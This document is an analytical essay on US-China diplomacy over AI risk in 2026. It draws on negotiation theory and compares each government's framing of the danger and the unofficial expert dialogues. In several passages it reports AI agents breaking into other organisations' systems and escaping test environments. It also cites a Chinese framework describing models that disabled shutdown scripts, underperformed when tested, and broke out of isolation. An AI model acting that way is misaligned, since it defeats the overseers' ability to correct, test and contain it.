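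The United States and China depend on each other in different ways on different subjects. In May 2026 Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep AI models away from non-state actors (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). Neither government can secure the models of the other country's companies, so each needs the other's help. Each also needs the other to warn it if an AI agent escapes its operators. On chips and the speed of development, by contrast, each government can mainly offer to stop doing something that the other dislikes.

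One would therefore expect the two governments to begin with criminals and accidents and avoid chips, which is roughly what happened in September 2026. A simpler explanation is that Washington did not want to bargain over its export controls, and the two explanations are hard to tell apart from outside.

### Does a race count as a stalemate?

Governments and rebels in the wars that Zartman studied could usually count their dead. Most of the harm that frontier AI might do is still in the future, and governments disagree about how much to expect, so it is difficult to identify the harm that would make a stalemate a "hurting" one.

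The stalemate is no easier to find, because a government that thinks it is winning a race does not see one. Bessent said in Beijing that the United States could hold "wholesome discussions" on AI with China because it was in the lead. He doubted that they would take place if China were as far ahead. His reason for talking was superiority rather than deadlock, which is almost the reverse of ripeness. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in September Trump agreed to the line for AI incidents but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

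Both men had domestic audiences, and a president who privately thought the race unwinnable might well say the same things. China's view is harder to judge. A government that is behind may not see a stalemate either if it expects to catch up. American restrictions on chip sales put pressure on China, but Zartman's Iranian example is a reason not to assume that this pressure will make Beijing more willing to accept limits.

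None of this contradicts the theories. Zartman was explaining why parties start to search for an agreed outcome, whereas the United States and China have so far agreed only to exchange views and warn each other of incidents. Pruitt's lower threshold for exploratory talks would allow for talking without negotiating. This is weak confirmation, however, because almost any theory would predict that rivals talk before they negotiate.

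### Whether a coming catastrophe can take the place of a stalemate

Someone applying ripeness to AI can reply that the pain need not have arrived yet. Zartman compares a stalemate to a plateau and a catastrophe to a precipice, where things suddenly get much worse. The catastrophe may be one that the parties have suffered, have narrowly avoided or see coming. His best example of a catastrophe the parties saw coming is South Africa, where he says both sides opened negotiations in 1990 because of what they feared rather than the casualties at the time.

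The South African case only partly supports the reply. Zartman and de Soto also write that President F. W. de Klerk could see that his government was already failing to provide the white minority with security and prosperity, and that the consequences were getting worse. So the government feared worse to come, but it was also already in a painful deadlock. Zartman treats catastrophe as a useful addition to a stalemate, not a substitute for one.

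Zartman says that a hurting stalemate changes the game the parties think they are playing from a prisoner's dilemma to chicken. In chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and the worst result for either is that neither swerves. A government that believes an unrestrained AI race could end in disaster for the winner as well as the loser is playing chicken, and has a reason to seek a joint way out. A government that fears losing the race more than anything else is not playing chicken. Bessent's warning about a Chinese victory puts him much closer to the second position.

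The incidents of 2026 do not seem to have changed this, though they probably made both governments readier to talk. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that high-level concern rose in both countries after Anthropic's April release of Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyberattack abilities. In May the two governments agreed to hold talks, and in September, after AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems, they agreed on a warning line. The sequence fits the idea that fear made them more willing to talk, although leaders who were meeting three times in a year had other reasons to announce something.

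But a break-in by an AI agent falls far short of a precipice. Bessent could blame the managers of one company, and Beijing could regard the agents as an American problem. The warning line also doesn't slow either country down, so both can go on competing. To have the same effect as a hurting stalemate, an incident would probably have to persuade both governments that their competition had caused it.

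### Talks held for their side effects

For *How Nations Negotiate* (1964), Iklé interviewed more than fifty diplomats and studied the records of recent diplomacy. He defined negotiation, in a passage Jeong quotes, as a process in which parties put forward explicit proposals "ostensibly for the purpose of reaching agreement". Because of the word "ostensibly", the definition also covers governments that have no such purpose. Iklé observed that talks can benefit a government whether or not they lead to an agreement, and he called these benefits side effects.

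Talks can show a government what its rival knows and fears, through the questions the rival asks and the subjects it refuses to discuss. They also let officials learn whom to call in an emergency and get some idea of how that person will react.

Talks can also serve as propaganda. *Words of War*, by the political scientist Eric Min, describes how Israeli diplomats helped draft a UN Security Council resolution in 1948 calling for a negotiated peace, although Israel was gaining ground in its war with the Arab states. They expected the Arab governments to reject it and take the blame, and this is what happened. Israel went on fighting in the Negev with fewer objections from abroad.

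Sometimes a government enters talks to influence an ally. In the 1970s, several NATO governments wanted to cut their conventional forces, and the United States feared that it would have to make up the difference. It proposed that NATO negotiate joint reductions with the Soviet Union and its allies. According to Min, both superpowers encouraged these talks hoping they would languish. NATO governments largely maintained their military spending while the talks went on.

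Delay is probably the most notorious side effect of talks. A government can use them to prepare for war, or to hold off an opponent's attack until the opponent has missed its chance. Hassan Rouhani, Iran's former chief nuclear negotiator, said that while he was talking with the Europeans in Tehran, Iran was installing equipment at its nuclear site in Isfahan. The calm from the talks helped Iran finish the work.

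Min thinks Iklé's discussion of side effects was too brief and unsystematic, and he puts more emphasis on the distinction between sincere and insincere talks. Talks are sincere if the parties want an agreement, even if they fail to get one, and insincere if a party is mainly using them for something else. He thinks stalling works because it can improve the position a party will be in if the talks fail, which negotiators call its best alternative to an agreement.

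Talking also has drawbacks, mainly that it can look like weakness. In the wars in Min's data, the two sides were negotiating on only about 17 percent of days. In a private message to Johnson in 1964, Fidel Castro said he hoped they could eventually negotiate, but added that Johnson should not take this as a sign of weakness. The danger is smaller in peacetime, but it still exists. Bessent's remark that the United States could talk because it was ahead may have been an attempt to avoid looking weak.

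### The argument over talking without an agreement

In July 2026, before the two governments had announced much about their new dialogue, former US officials argued that it would serve American security even if it was only dialogue for its own sake. Chow's report quotes Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010. She told an Asia Society event in San Francisco that talks give the United States "visibility into where China is going" with AI, including its successes and failures. She said that refusing to talk would mean giving up the chance to understand China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them.

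This is Iklé's intelligence side effect, stated so openly that it may defeat its purpose. Chinese officials can read the South China Morning Post, where the report appeared. If they conclude that the Americans have come to look for weaknesses, they will probably say less and may send less knowledgeable people.

Opponents of such talks can answer that the rival learns things too. Bessent said in November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release. A good description of how a laboratory tests for a dangerous ability may reveal something about whether its models have it. The information a government gets in return may also be false. Wirtz notes in *Strategic Denial and Deception* that diplomats can pass on planted information convincingly because they seem to have come across it by accident.

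The other objection is that talks give a rival time, as they did for Iran, where Rouhani's talks helped create the calm in which the country could finish its work. The objection applies differently to AI, because companies in both countries keep training models while officials meet, so a meeting does not by itself put either country ahead. It would if one government gave up something to protect the talks, such as a planned tightening of chip controls.

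More general writing on diplomacy does not settle the question. In *International Negotiations*, Ford and Feith (2009), both former officials in George W. Bush's administration, argue that every way of dealing with an adversary, including ordinary diplomacy, has pros and cons. Brewer, in *Negotiating an Age of Conquest*, wants the United States to negotiate earlier and more willingly, but also to judge when not to negotiate and to keep improving its alternatives while it talks.

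The argument for talking without an agreement seems strongest where a government has to reveal least. Deciding whom to call about a runaway AI agent reveals almost nothing and could prevent a serious misunderstanding. The argument seems weaker for comparing the results of tests on unreleased models, because each government would be relying on its officials to learn more than they disclose, which both sides cannot do at once.

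### When it pays to keep talking

A simple calculation shows how talks can continue with hardly any prospect of agreement. Suppose that a government enters talks if

chance of agreement × value of agreement + side effects > cost of talking.

The drawbacks of talking include the secrets the government may give away, the harm done by delay, and criticism at home. The table uses invented numbers in arbitrary units. Governments A and B would gain equally from an agreement and face the same drawbacks, but A has come mainly for an agreement and B mainly for the side effects of talking.

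| | Government A | Government B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of agreement | 30% | 2% |
| Value of agreement | 100 | 100 |
| Chance × value | 30 | 2 |
| Side effects | 5 | 25 |
| **Total benefit** | **35** | **27** |
| Secrets lost | 8 | 8 |
| Harm from delay | 6 | 6 |
| Criticism at home | 6 | 6 |
| **Total cost** | **20** | **20** |
| **Net benefit** | **15** | **7** |

Both governments attend. Government A would leave if the chance of agreement fell below 15 percent, because its total benefit would then be less than 20. Government B would stay even if agreement became impossible, because the side effects alone are worth 25 to it. It would leave only if that value fell below 18, perhaps because the other side had stopped sending well-informed officials. If both governments are like B, the talks can stall, with meetings repeating for years.

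Government B is not acting in bad faith, because it would welcome an agreement even though it doesn't expect one. Another hypothetical government, C, has the same costs and side effects as B but would lose 50 from an agreement, perhaps because it hopes to win the race. With a 2 percent chance of agreement, its total benefit is 24, so it also attends. If the chance rises to 20 percent, its benefit falls to 15, which is less than the cost of the talks. It must then walk out or find a way to make agreement less likely.

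Governments that intend to negotiate and those that don't look the same until agreement comes within reach. The difference is clearest when one side makes a good offer. A government that intends to negotiate is likely to respond with more detail and send more senior people, while one that doesn't is likely to raise new difficulties.

The sum leaves out a lot. Different agencies within a government would fill in the table differently. Side effects and the chance of agreement also affect each other, since officials who learn more about a rival may find a bargain nobody had noticed.

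### What insincere negotiators do

Glozman, Barak-Corren and Yaniv (2013) tried to observe this behaviour directly in *False Negotiations*. They had 19 pairs of students bargain online over a week. One student in each pair played a government agency, and the other played a technology company that wanted a grant and freedom to hire workers from outside the area. Ten of the companies had an incentive to reach agreement. The other nine were told privately that the agency's official was about to retire and that the successor would offer better terms, so they gained by avoiding a deal. However, they stood to lose badly if the agency broke off the talks and turned to a competitor. The researchers did not tell anyone which tactics to use.

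Nine of the ten sincere pairs reached agreement, compared with two of the nine false ones. The false negotiators waited about 27 minutes of negotiating time before making a concrete offer, against about 17 for the sincere ones, and said roughly half as much about the issues. They talked about cooperation more than twice as often and cited outside constraints, such as demanding shareholders, about seven times as often, although their instructions included no such constraints. Four of the nine used an option to send a representative who could not sign a deal, which no sincere negotiator did.

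The agencies facing false negotiators were no more likely than the others to report that their partner wanted no agreement or was stalling for time. But they rated their partners worse on all 14 questions about feelings and conduct, finding them more frustrating and less flexible, for instance. They had apparently sensed that something was wrong but had not worked out what.

This was a small experiment with students, who exchanged messages instead of meeting, and several of the differences only just reached statistical significance. Glozman and colleagues also warn that no single sign is enough, because honest negotiators stall and bluff too, so suspicion should rest on several signs together.

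Even several of these signs together are hard to interpret in talks on AI, because warm words about cooperation and a lack of concrete offers, which are signs of bad faith in a negotiation, are normal in a dialogue. The signs become informative only once a government has said it wants to negotiate a particular commitment. Working on alternatives during the talks, as Brewer recommends, is not a sign of bad faith at any stage.

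Governments' motives for talking can also change. In July 1919, during their war, Polish and Soviet Russian envoys met to seek a compromise but failed to reach one. Their governments met again in August 1920, this time in Minsk. According to Min, each side made demands it expected the other to refuse, because both wanted to see who would win the battle for Warsaw. They signed a peace protocol in October.

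Zartman thinks a sense of ripeness may turn talks held for side effects into genuine ones, and Iran may be a later example. Rouhani, who had described using talks to gain time, became president in 2013. Two years later, his government accepted limits on Iran's nuclear programme in exchange for sanctions relief.

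## Agreeing on what the problem is

In July 2026 a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at China's cyberspace regulator, called for vigilance about frontier models that escape their test environments and attack real systems, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Later that month Bessent proposed that the US and China notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that analysts took this as a sign that both governments recognised the risks as urgent. Experts in both countries had been warning about loss of control since at least 2024, and by September 2026 officials were treating it as something that could happen to their own country.

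The first of Tomlin's steps requires officials to worry about a danger and conclude that their own government cannot deal with it alone. They then have to describe the danger in a way the other government can accept, and they can fail to do this even when both governments fear much the same thing.

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development for the sake of safety. He proposed that an independent evaluator work inside each laboratory with continuing access to training. But he also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world, and he wanted to block chip sales to China. Two days later, China's Foreign Ministry said that spreading "threat narratives" would only disrupt global governance. The analyst Poe Zhao, interviewed in *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* in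 The Indian Express, pointed out that the ministry was responding to Amodei's framing and took no position on any particular way of slowing development. That framing gave Beijing an easy reason to reject the safety measures, though it might have rejected them anyway.

### The American definition

The main American document, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), presents AI as a race that the United States must win and treats frontier risk mainly as a matter of national security. The most powerful systems may soon help people carry out cyberattacks or develop chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, so the plan directs CAISI to work with developers to test them. Because American models lead, the White House expects foreign adversaries to soon have models with similar dangers. CAISI must also check adversaries' models for hidden backdoors, and Chinese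 models for agreement with Communist Party talking points.

The plan comes closest to discussing loss of control in a passage on research. The White House acknowledges that even specialists often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. This worries it partly because unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence. It proposes a research programme on understanding and controlling these systems. The programme would make AI safer, but its stated purpose is to let the United States use AI more fully in high-stakes work.

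By autumn 2026 American officials were describing the danger more broadly. Bessent named uncontrollable agents and non-state actors, including hackers, as threats the two countries needed to discuss. On 10 November he told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings between the two countries' systems. Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reports that he also warned against illusions about their differences.

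The older concern about China itself remained. On 8 September three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" of distillation. Distillation means training a model on the output of a stronger one. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. China called the accusation groundless.

### The Chinese definition

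China describes the problem differently to foreign governments and to its own companies. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is meant for foreign governments. It calls AI an international public good, and only one of its 13 points is mainly about safety. Most of the others concern development, such as building data centres, sharing data, supporting open-source software, and helping poorer countries use AI. On this view, unequal access to AI is part of the problem. In a further plan in July 2026, the government promised to help bridge what the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) calls the global "intelligence divide".

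The safety point is more practical than the rest of the 2025 plan might lead readers to expect. In it, China proposes that countries share information about AI threats and develop emergency responses, similar to the notification system Bessent proposed fourteen months later.

China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) offers guidance to the country's own developers. National Technical Committee 260, which sets cybersecurity standards, prepared it under the guidance of the cyberspace regulator. The framework sorts risks into those inherent in the technology, those that come from using it, and wider effects on society, including the possibility that AI escapes human control. It is not legally binding, although binding rules cover some of the same ground.

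Its account of loss of control is surprisingly specific. One panel describes models that altered or disabled a shutdown script to keep working, others that deliberately performed worse when they detected a test, and others that broke out of isolation and entered real systems to improve their test scores. In the preface, the committee raises the prospect of AI improving itself until its speed and direction exceed human control. It calls for common guidelines on catastrophic risk but names promoting innovation as the first priority.

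China published earlier versions of the framework in 2024 and 2025, so its definition has changed quickly. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found that a new Chinese standards roadmap showed growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. In commentary reported by China Daily (2025), Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory said the aim of the second version had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control.

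In the third version, the committee also lists countries that use technological monopolies and export controls to cut off the supply of chips, software and services among the risks inherent in AI. No American government is likely to accept this clause, because it makes American policy one of the dangers that AI governance is supposed to deal with, although a company that suddenly loses its supply of chips may well have a safety problem.

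### Where the two definitions meet

Part of the difficulty is linguistic. Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security". It appears as "safety" in the framework's official English title and as part of "cybersecurity" in the committee's English name. In Washington the choice between the two words has become political. Vice-President JD Vance said in Paris in 2025 that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", and the Trump administration has mostly avoided the term. Two officials could therefore agree to discuss *anquan* but understand the agreement differently.

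| Subject | United States | China | How they compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that escape their operators | Bessent names them as a shared threat | Regulators warn of models that break out of tests and attack real systems | Substantial overlap |
| Cyberattacks by criminals | A national security risk from frontier models | AI lets people with little skill mount complex attacks | Substantial overlap |
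| "Safety" | A word the administration tends to avoid | Covers technical failure, but also unlawful content | Same word, wider meaning in China |
| "Security" | Includes protecting American technology from theft and keeping a lead | Includes a reliable supply of foreign chips and software | Same word, conflicting aims |
| "Control" | Research on keeping models in check, and controls on exports | Keeping AI under human control, partly through state oversight | Some overlap, but export controls are a source of conflict |
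| Unequal access | A market for American exports to friendly countries | A problem that governance should correct | Little overlap |

The subjects each side wants to avoid follow from these definitions. Washington kept export controls out of the discussion of AI in September 2026. The Action Plan also directs American diplomats to oppose burdensome regulation and Chinese influence in the UN and similar bodies, whereas China wants the UN to be the main channel. Beijing objects to measures that would stop it from catching up, so a freeze at present levels is unattractive to it. It also rejects the premise of any discussion of distillation. Each government has excluded from the talks something the other considers central to security.

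### What researchers found when they compared the documents

The most systematic comparison predates most of these documents. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 44 government and company documents collected in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American. Researchers fluent in both languages read them line by line in the original. They marked 430 passages by the risk or governance method each discussed, and two of them then separately judged how far the countries agreed on each subject. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country was telling its own people.

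They found strong agreement on two risks, unreliable systems and users not knowing enough about how a system works. Agreement was moderate on five others, including bias, weak cybersecurity and dangerous capabilities, and weak only on privacy. The two countries agreed less about what to do, with strong agreement only on using AI to improve safety and on consulting a wide range of people.

The "moderate" score for dangerous capabilities obscures a difference in what the two countries were testing for. Both tested models for knowledge of hazardous chemicals, but a Chinese state-linked think tank classed this as a content issue, alongside gambling and pornography. American officials wanted to know how much a model would help someone build a weapon beyond what they could already find on the internet. A model could pass the Chinese test by refusing to discuss forbidden subjects and still fail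 the American one if someone got round the refusals. If the two governments exchange best practices for testing, as Bessent expects, they should first make sure they are testing for the same thing.

Siddiqui and colleagues wanted governments to discuss tests for dangerous capabilities and ways to keep advanced models away from non-state actors, although agreement on these subjects was only moderate and was stronger on others. They suggested that reliability could go to technical standards bodies. They acknowledged that dialogue is not always most valuable where there is common ground. This seems right, since two governments have little reason to send ministers to discuss a subject that they already agree on and that threatens neither of them.

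The study did not include a formal measure of how consistently the researchers marked the passages, and much of its American material came from Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump has since rescinded. Some of its findings are also out of date. In 2024 the researchers found only some evidence of Chinese concern about models that evade human control, but Framework 3.0 describes such behaviour in detail, which suggests the countries now agree more on this risk. On bias and misinformation they have probably moved apart, because under the Action Plan, the US standards agency is to remove diversity and misinformation from its risk framework.

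*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) compared public statements by leading technical and policy figures in the US and China. Experts in both countries worried about AI escaping human control and about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. These statements are useful evidence of what experts think, but those who speak publicly about extreme risks may not be typical, and they do not decide what governments will discuss. Brian Tse, who runs the research group Concordia AI, said in September 2026 that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ in how they frame and rank them.

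More recent comparisons cover fewer documents. Just Security compared the two countries' 2025 plans and noted that the American plan alleges Chinese interference in international bodies, while the Chinese plan names no other country. A commentary in the South Korean outlet OhmyNews argued that Americans fear technology escaping human control, while China fears it escaping the order of the state and society. That overstates the contrast, because the White House also cares a great deal about state power. But the commentary is right that the Chinese list of risks is longer. It includes threats to official ideology and cultural diversity, and an appendix makes respect for sovereignty a principle of trustworthy AI.

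### What shared scientific assessments can do

Governments can narrow such differences by asking scientists for a common account of the evidence. After the Bletchley summit in 2023, Britain commissioned the International AI Safety Report, whose latest edition came out in February 2026. Independent experts write it under Bengio, with advice from a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and several international organisations. The writers assess what AI can do, what might go wrong and how well safeguards work, but they are not allowed to recommend particular policies.

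The UN General Assembly established a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. The Assembly appoints the panel's 40 members on the Secretary-General's recommendation, and they serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. The panel's annual report may inform policy but not prescribe it, and its remit excludes military uses of AI.

These assessments can give officials a description of the danger that did not come from a rival. A Chinese minister could hardly repeat Amodei's warning about uncontrolled AI when it came with a demand to cut off China's chips. The minister could cite a UN panel's description of the same danger without seeming to accept that demand. The rule against recommendations also lets governments take part without fearing that the experts will commit them to anything, but it prevents the experts from telling governments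 whether a danger calls for negotiation.

Neither assessment appears to have changed the American or Chinese position so far. A month before the Assembly created the UN panel, China was already calling for it to start work, so China did not need persuading. The United States voted against the appointment of the panel's members in February 2026.

Chinese regulators changed their account of loss of control between 2024 and 2026, but the committee cites industry reports for its examples of disobedient models. The American position changed after a series of incidents. The International AI Safety Report may have influenced the officials and advisers who drafted these documents, which outsiders would find hard to detect. But the public evidence suggests that break-ins by real AI agents did more to change the two governments' positions than either group of scientists did.

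### Whether talks need a shared definition

The two governments agreed to a dialogue in September 2026 without agreeing on what makes AI dangerous. Egypt and Israel had made peace to address different concerns, as Ury pointed out, and a dialogue requires much less than a peace treaty. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thought the two countries could set up a notification system without first trusting each other, as long as they recognised that they were both vulnerable.

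Compatible interests are enough to begin talks, but to operate a warning line, the two governments must also agree on which events warrant a call, even if they disagree about why those events happen. In comments published by The Straits Times, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether an "incident" would mean a stolen model, an intrusion using AI or a market crash. Washington might want to include the theft of a model, and Beijing might suspect that this was another way to raise the issue of distillation.

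By this standard, the first of Tomlin's steps is only partly complete. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said in September 2026 that no country or company could find effective solutions alone. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) reports that he wanted all countries to build a global framework, with the UN in the main role. So China has put negotiation among its options, at least in public, but in a forum that Washington distrusts. Both governments see a problem that requires talks, but the United States prefers to talk directly to China and has not said that it wants to negotiate limits.

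A risk meets the weaker test of compatible interests if it could harm both countries, each needs the other's help to deal with it, and helping would not set either back much in the race. Escaped AI agents meet this test best. Chinese laboratories face this problem as well as American ones. In August 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got past the controls of a British government test environment. The risk of AI taking charge of nuclear weapons also meets the test, and Biden and Xi had already agreed in 2024 that humans should stay in charge of them.

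Misuse by criminals only partly meets the test. The governments can warn each other about hackers and terrorists without giving up much. But both promote open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The Chinese committee acknowledges that users can remove the safeguards from such models and that developers cannot repair every copy. The White House lets developers decide whether to release them. The two governments may therefore agree that criminal misuse is a problem but still refuse to restrict open-weight models, which are one of the easiest ways for criminals to get a capable model.

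Self-improving AI is harder to agree on. It could harm both the United States and China, and neither can stop the other's laboratories from pursuing it. But the obvious response is to slow development, which Trump is reluctant to require and China would probably see as a way of keeping it behind. The two governments could compare warning signs without agreeing to act on them.

Chips and distillation do not work as a shared problem because the United States and China each see the other's conduct as the danger, and a remedy for one would be a loss for the other. Some descriptions of cyber risk have the same flaw. In September 2026 China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that advanced American models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. Washington can help if the problem is that hackers might obtain such a model, but the two governments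 have little to discuss if the problem is that the United States has one.

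## Unofficial channels and what they pass to governments

Experts can discuss a danger before their governments have agreed on how to describe it, and they can keep talking after officials stop meeting. Xiao Qian pointed out in September 2026 that the United States and China had gone more than two years without official talks on AI (*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao 2026). Xiao is deputy director of the Tsinghua University centre that runs an unofficial dialogue with Brookings. The two institutions held three rounds of this dialogue between January 2025 and June 2026, while there were no official talks.

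The effect of unofficial meetings on diplomacy depends on whether an idea reaches an official who can act on it, and outsiders rarely see that happen.

### How a meeting works

*International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) is a guide for people who organise Track 2 meetings on AI. It draws on mediators' handbooks and earlier examples, especially the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear arms control from 1957. The three acknowledged that they had little experience of AI safety dialogues. Heide later co-founded the Safe AI Forum, which runs one of the main series of these dialogues, so the guide partly describes what one organiser set out to do.

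A university, think tank or private mediator usually convenes the meeting. Both sides must regard the convener as fair, so the source of its funding matters. Pugwash lost credibility in the United States because much of its money came from Cyrus Eaton, whom Americans saw as biased towards communism. The convener also looks for a neutral location, such as Singapore or Switzerland.

Some conveners interview the parties one at a time before bringing them together. Laue did this in a dispute over a highway in Fort Worth, Texas. He and a colleague interviewed 26 people before the seven main parties received invitations to a first meeting. He found that most people soon became interested in analysing the dispute, which turned their attention away from their opponents.

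The best participants know the subject, will consider ideas beyond their government's position, and have contacts in the organisations the convener hopes to influence. Guest and colleagues generally favour also inviting people from other countries, so that a US-China meeting feels less like a contest. But many of the other leading AI experts come from American allies, which could leave the Chinese participants feeling outnumbered. At a Track 1.5 meeting, officials join the experts unofficially, so they can hear and respond to ideas without committing their governments.

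The Chatham House rule normally applies to these dialogues. Organisers may also withhold some participants' names from the public, though Guest and colleagues think it neither possible nor desirable to hide them from governments. Another sensible rule is to avoid sharing technical details that would help a rival build more powerful AI.

During the meeting, a facilitator tries to stop people from just repeating official positions. Guest and colleagues cite a case from the Track 2 practitioner Peter Jones, in which each side thought its own politics were messy and the other's were orderly, so each was waiting for the other to move first. Jones ended the deadlock by pointing this out. A facilitator can also give a difficult question to a small group with something in common. Jones's example is Indian and Pakistani submariners, who might get further than their full delegations.

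Participants may then draft a statement, a glossary or a list of proposals. Publishing it shows both governments that experts on the other side are worried too, which may ease each government's fear that the other won't match its precautions. But Guest and colleagues expect most of the influence to come from private conversations between participants and the organisations they belong to. For example, a participant might describe an idea to a former colleague in a ministry, who might put it into a policy paper or a leader's speaking notes. The convener does not control these last steps.

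### Three prenegotiations that succeeded

Pruitt, whose readiness theory treats willingness to negotiate as a matter of degree, compared three ethnic conflicts in which secret contacts came before formal negotiation. The contacts gave each side some optimism that the other would agree to a tolerable settlement. In the table, PLO stands for the Palestine Liberation Organization and ANC for the African National Congress. Sinn Féin was the political arm of the Irish Republican Army (IRA).

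| Case | Main channel | Length | Second channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo | Israeli academics close to their government met PLO officers, with Norwegians in the chair | Five meetings over about four months before Israel sent diplomats | Two intermediaries carried messages between Israel's prime minister and the PLO's leader, Yasser Arafat |
| South Africa | White academics close to their government met ANC officers in England | About three years | Nelson Mandela, still a prisoner, had about 50 meetings with members of the government |
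| Northern Ireland | Sinn Féin and the British government communicated through a moderate nationalist leader and Irish officials | About nine years | An intermediary linked British intelligence with Sinn Féin's deputy leader |

In all three cases the parties began by exchanging goals and worries, until each believed the other was serious about ending the conflict. They then worked out the framework of a settlement in much more detail than is usual before negotiations. In the South African talks, the ANC's representatives wanted to abolish apartheid and give every citizen an equal vote. The white academics did not reject this but asked what would happen to white people's economic, political and cultural rights, and the ANC side reassured them on most points.

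Pruitt attributes the slower pace in Northern Ireland mainly to a lack of positive interdependence. White South African leaders needed the ANC's help to end unrest and sanctions, whereas the IRA could offer Britain little except an end to its attacks. The IRA had also fought a bloodier campaign than the ANC or the PLO.

His most useful finding for AI is that a leader who hears the same conciliatory message from two separate groups has more reason to believe it. The repetition also suggests that the message has wide support on the other side, and that the people delivering it are honest and well informed. A second channel is also a backup if the first one fails. In Northern Ireland, leaders on both sides were embarrassed when a reporter exposed their contacts through British intelligence, and they stopped them, but the longer chain through Irish politicians kept working.

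All three cases are successes, so they cannot show how often similar contacts fail. Pruitt calls his conclusions tentative and wants further research to test them. The Israeli-Palestinian settlement, one of the three successes, held for only seven years. The participants were also closer to power than most scientists who meet to discuss AI. The PLO and the ANC sent their own officers, who could bring back something close to an offer.

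### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

The longest-running AI channel covered here began when Brookings approached a former Chinese vice-foreign minister, after a forum at Tsinghua in July 2019, about a dialogue on AI and national security. The teams first met that October. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, said in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025) that the founders feared an arms race combined with poor communication could lead to a conflict neither country wanted.

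For the first few years, the teams exchanged memos but published nothing about their meetings. Some memos described the ways AI systems fail. Meserole thought these were among the most valuable, because a government that believes its rival is ignorant of the dangers has an excuse to cut corners on safety. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution wrote scenarios about accidents in which nobody could tell whether the United States or China was at fault. Later, Americans and Chinese played war games on the same team.

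The teams also compiled a glossary. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, they discussed the first six terms, including "lethality" and "autonomous weapons systems", in Munich in February 2024. They compared the definitions their governments already used instead of trying to write a common one. Dong Ting of Tsinghua said this was possible even when substantive dialogue had become difficult. By June 2026, Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy counted 14 rounds.

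### Company and scientific meetings since 2023

In July and October 2023, scientists and policy experts from the frontier AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met Chinese experts in Geneva, according to a Financial Times investigation summarised in Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation that specialises in the Middle East and North Africa, convened the meetings. Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'* adds that the Chinese side came from Tsinghua and state-backed institutions, and that ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part. The North American participants could therefore describe practice inside their own laboratories, but no one from these three large Chinese developers was there to do the same.

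One participant said that further meetings would focus on technical proposals for making AI systems fit each society's laws and culture, according to The Virginia Star's *U.S. Firms Worked Covertly with Chinese Experts to Brainstorm AI Policy* (2024). Because the meetings were private, it is difficult to say whether any of these proposals reached a government.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are much more public, and each meeting has produced a statement. Bengio convened the first meeting with Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu. The signatory counts below come from the lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*, and the account of the London meeting comes from Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

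| Meeting | Who signed or attended | Main request |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | 19 signatories, including the four conveners | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance |
| Beijing, March 2024 | 24, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the former diplomat Fu Ying | A ban on AI that can copy or improve itself autonomously, seek power, deceive its creators, or enable weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks |
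| Venice, September 2024 | 31, including the former Irish president Mary Robinson | Emergency agreements between states, safety guarantees from developers, and research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | 32, including two people from a Chinese state research academy | Compulsory safety testing and internationally verifiable red lines |
| London, April 2026 | The four original conveners were among those attending | Joint prevention of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

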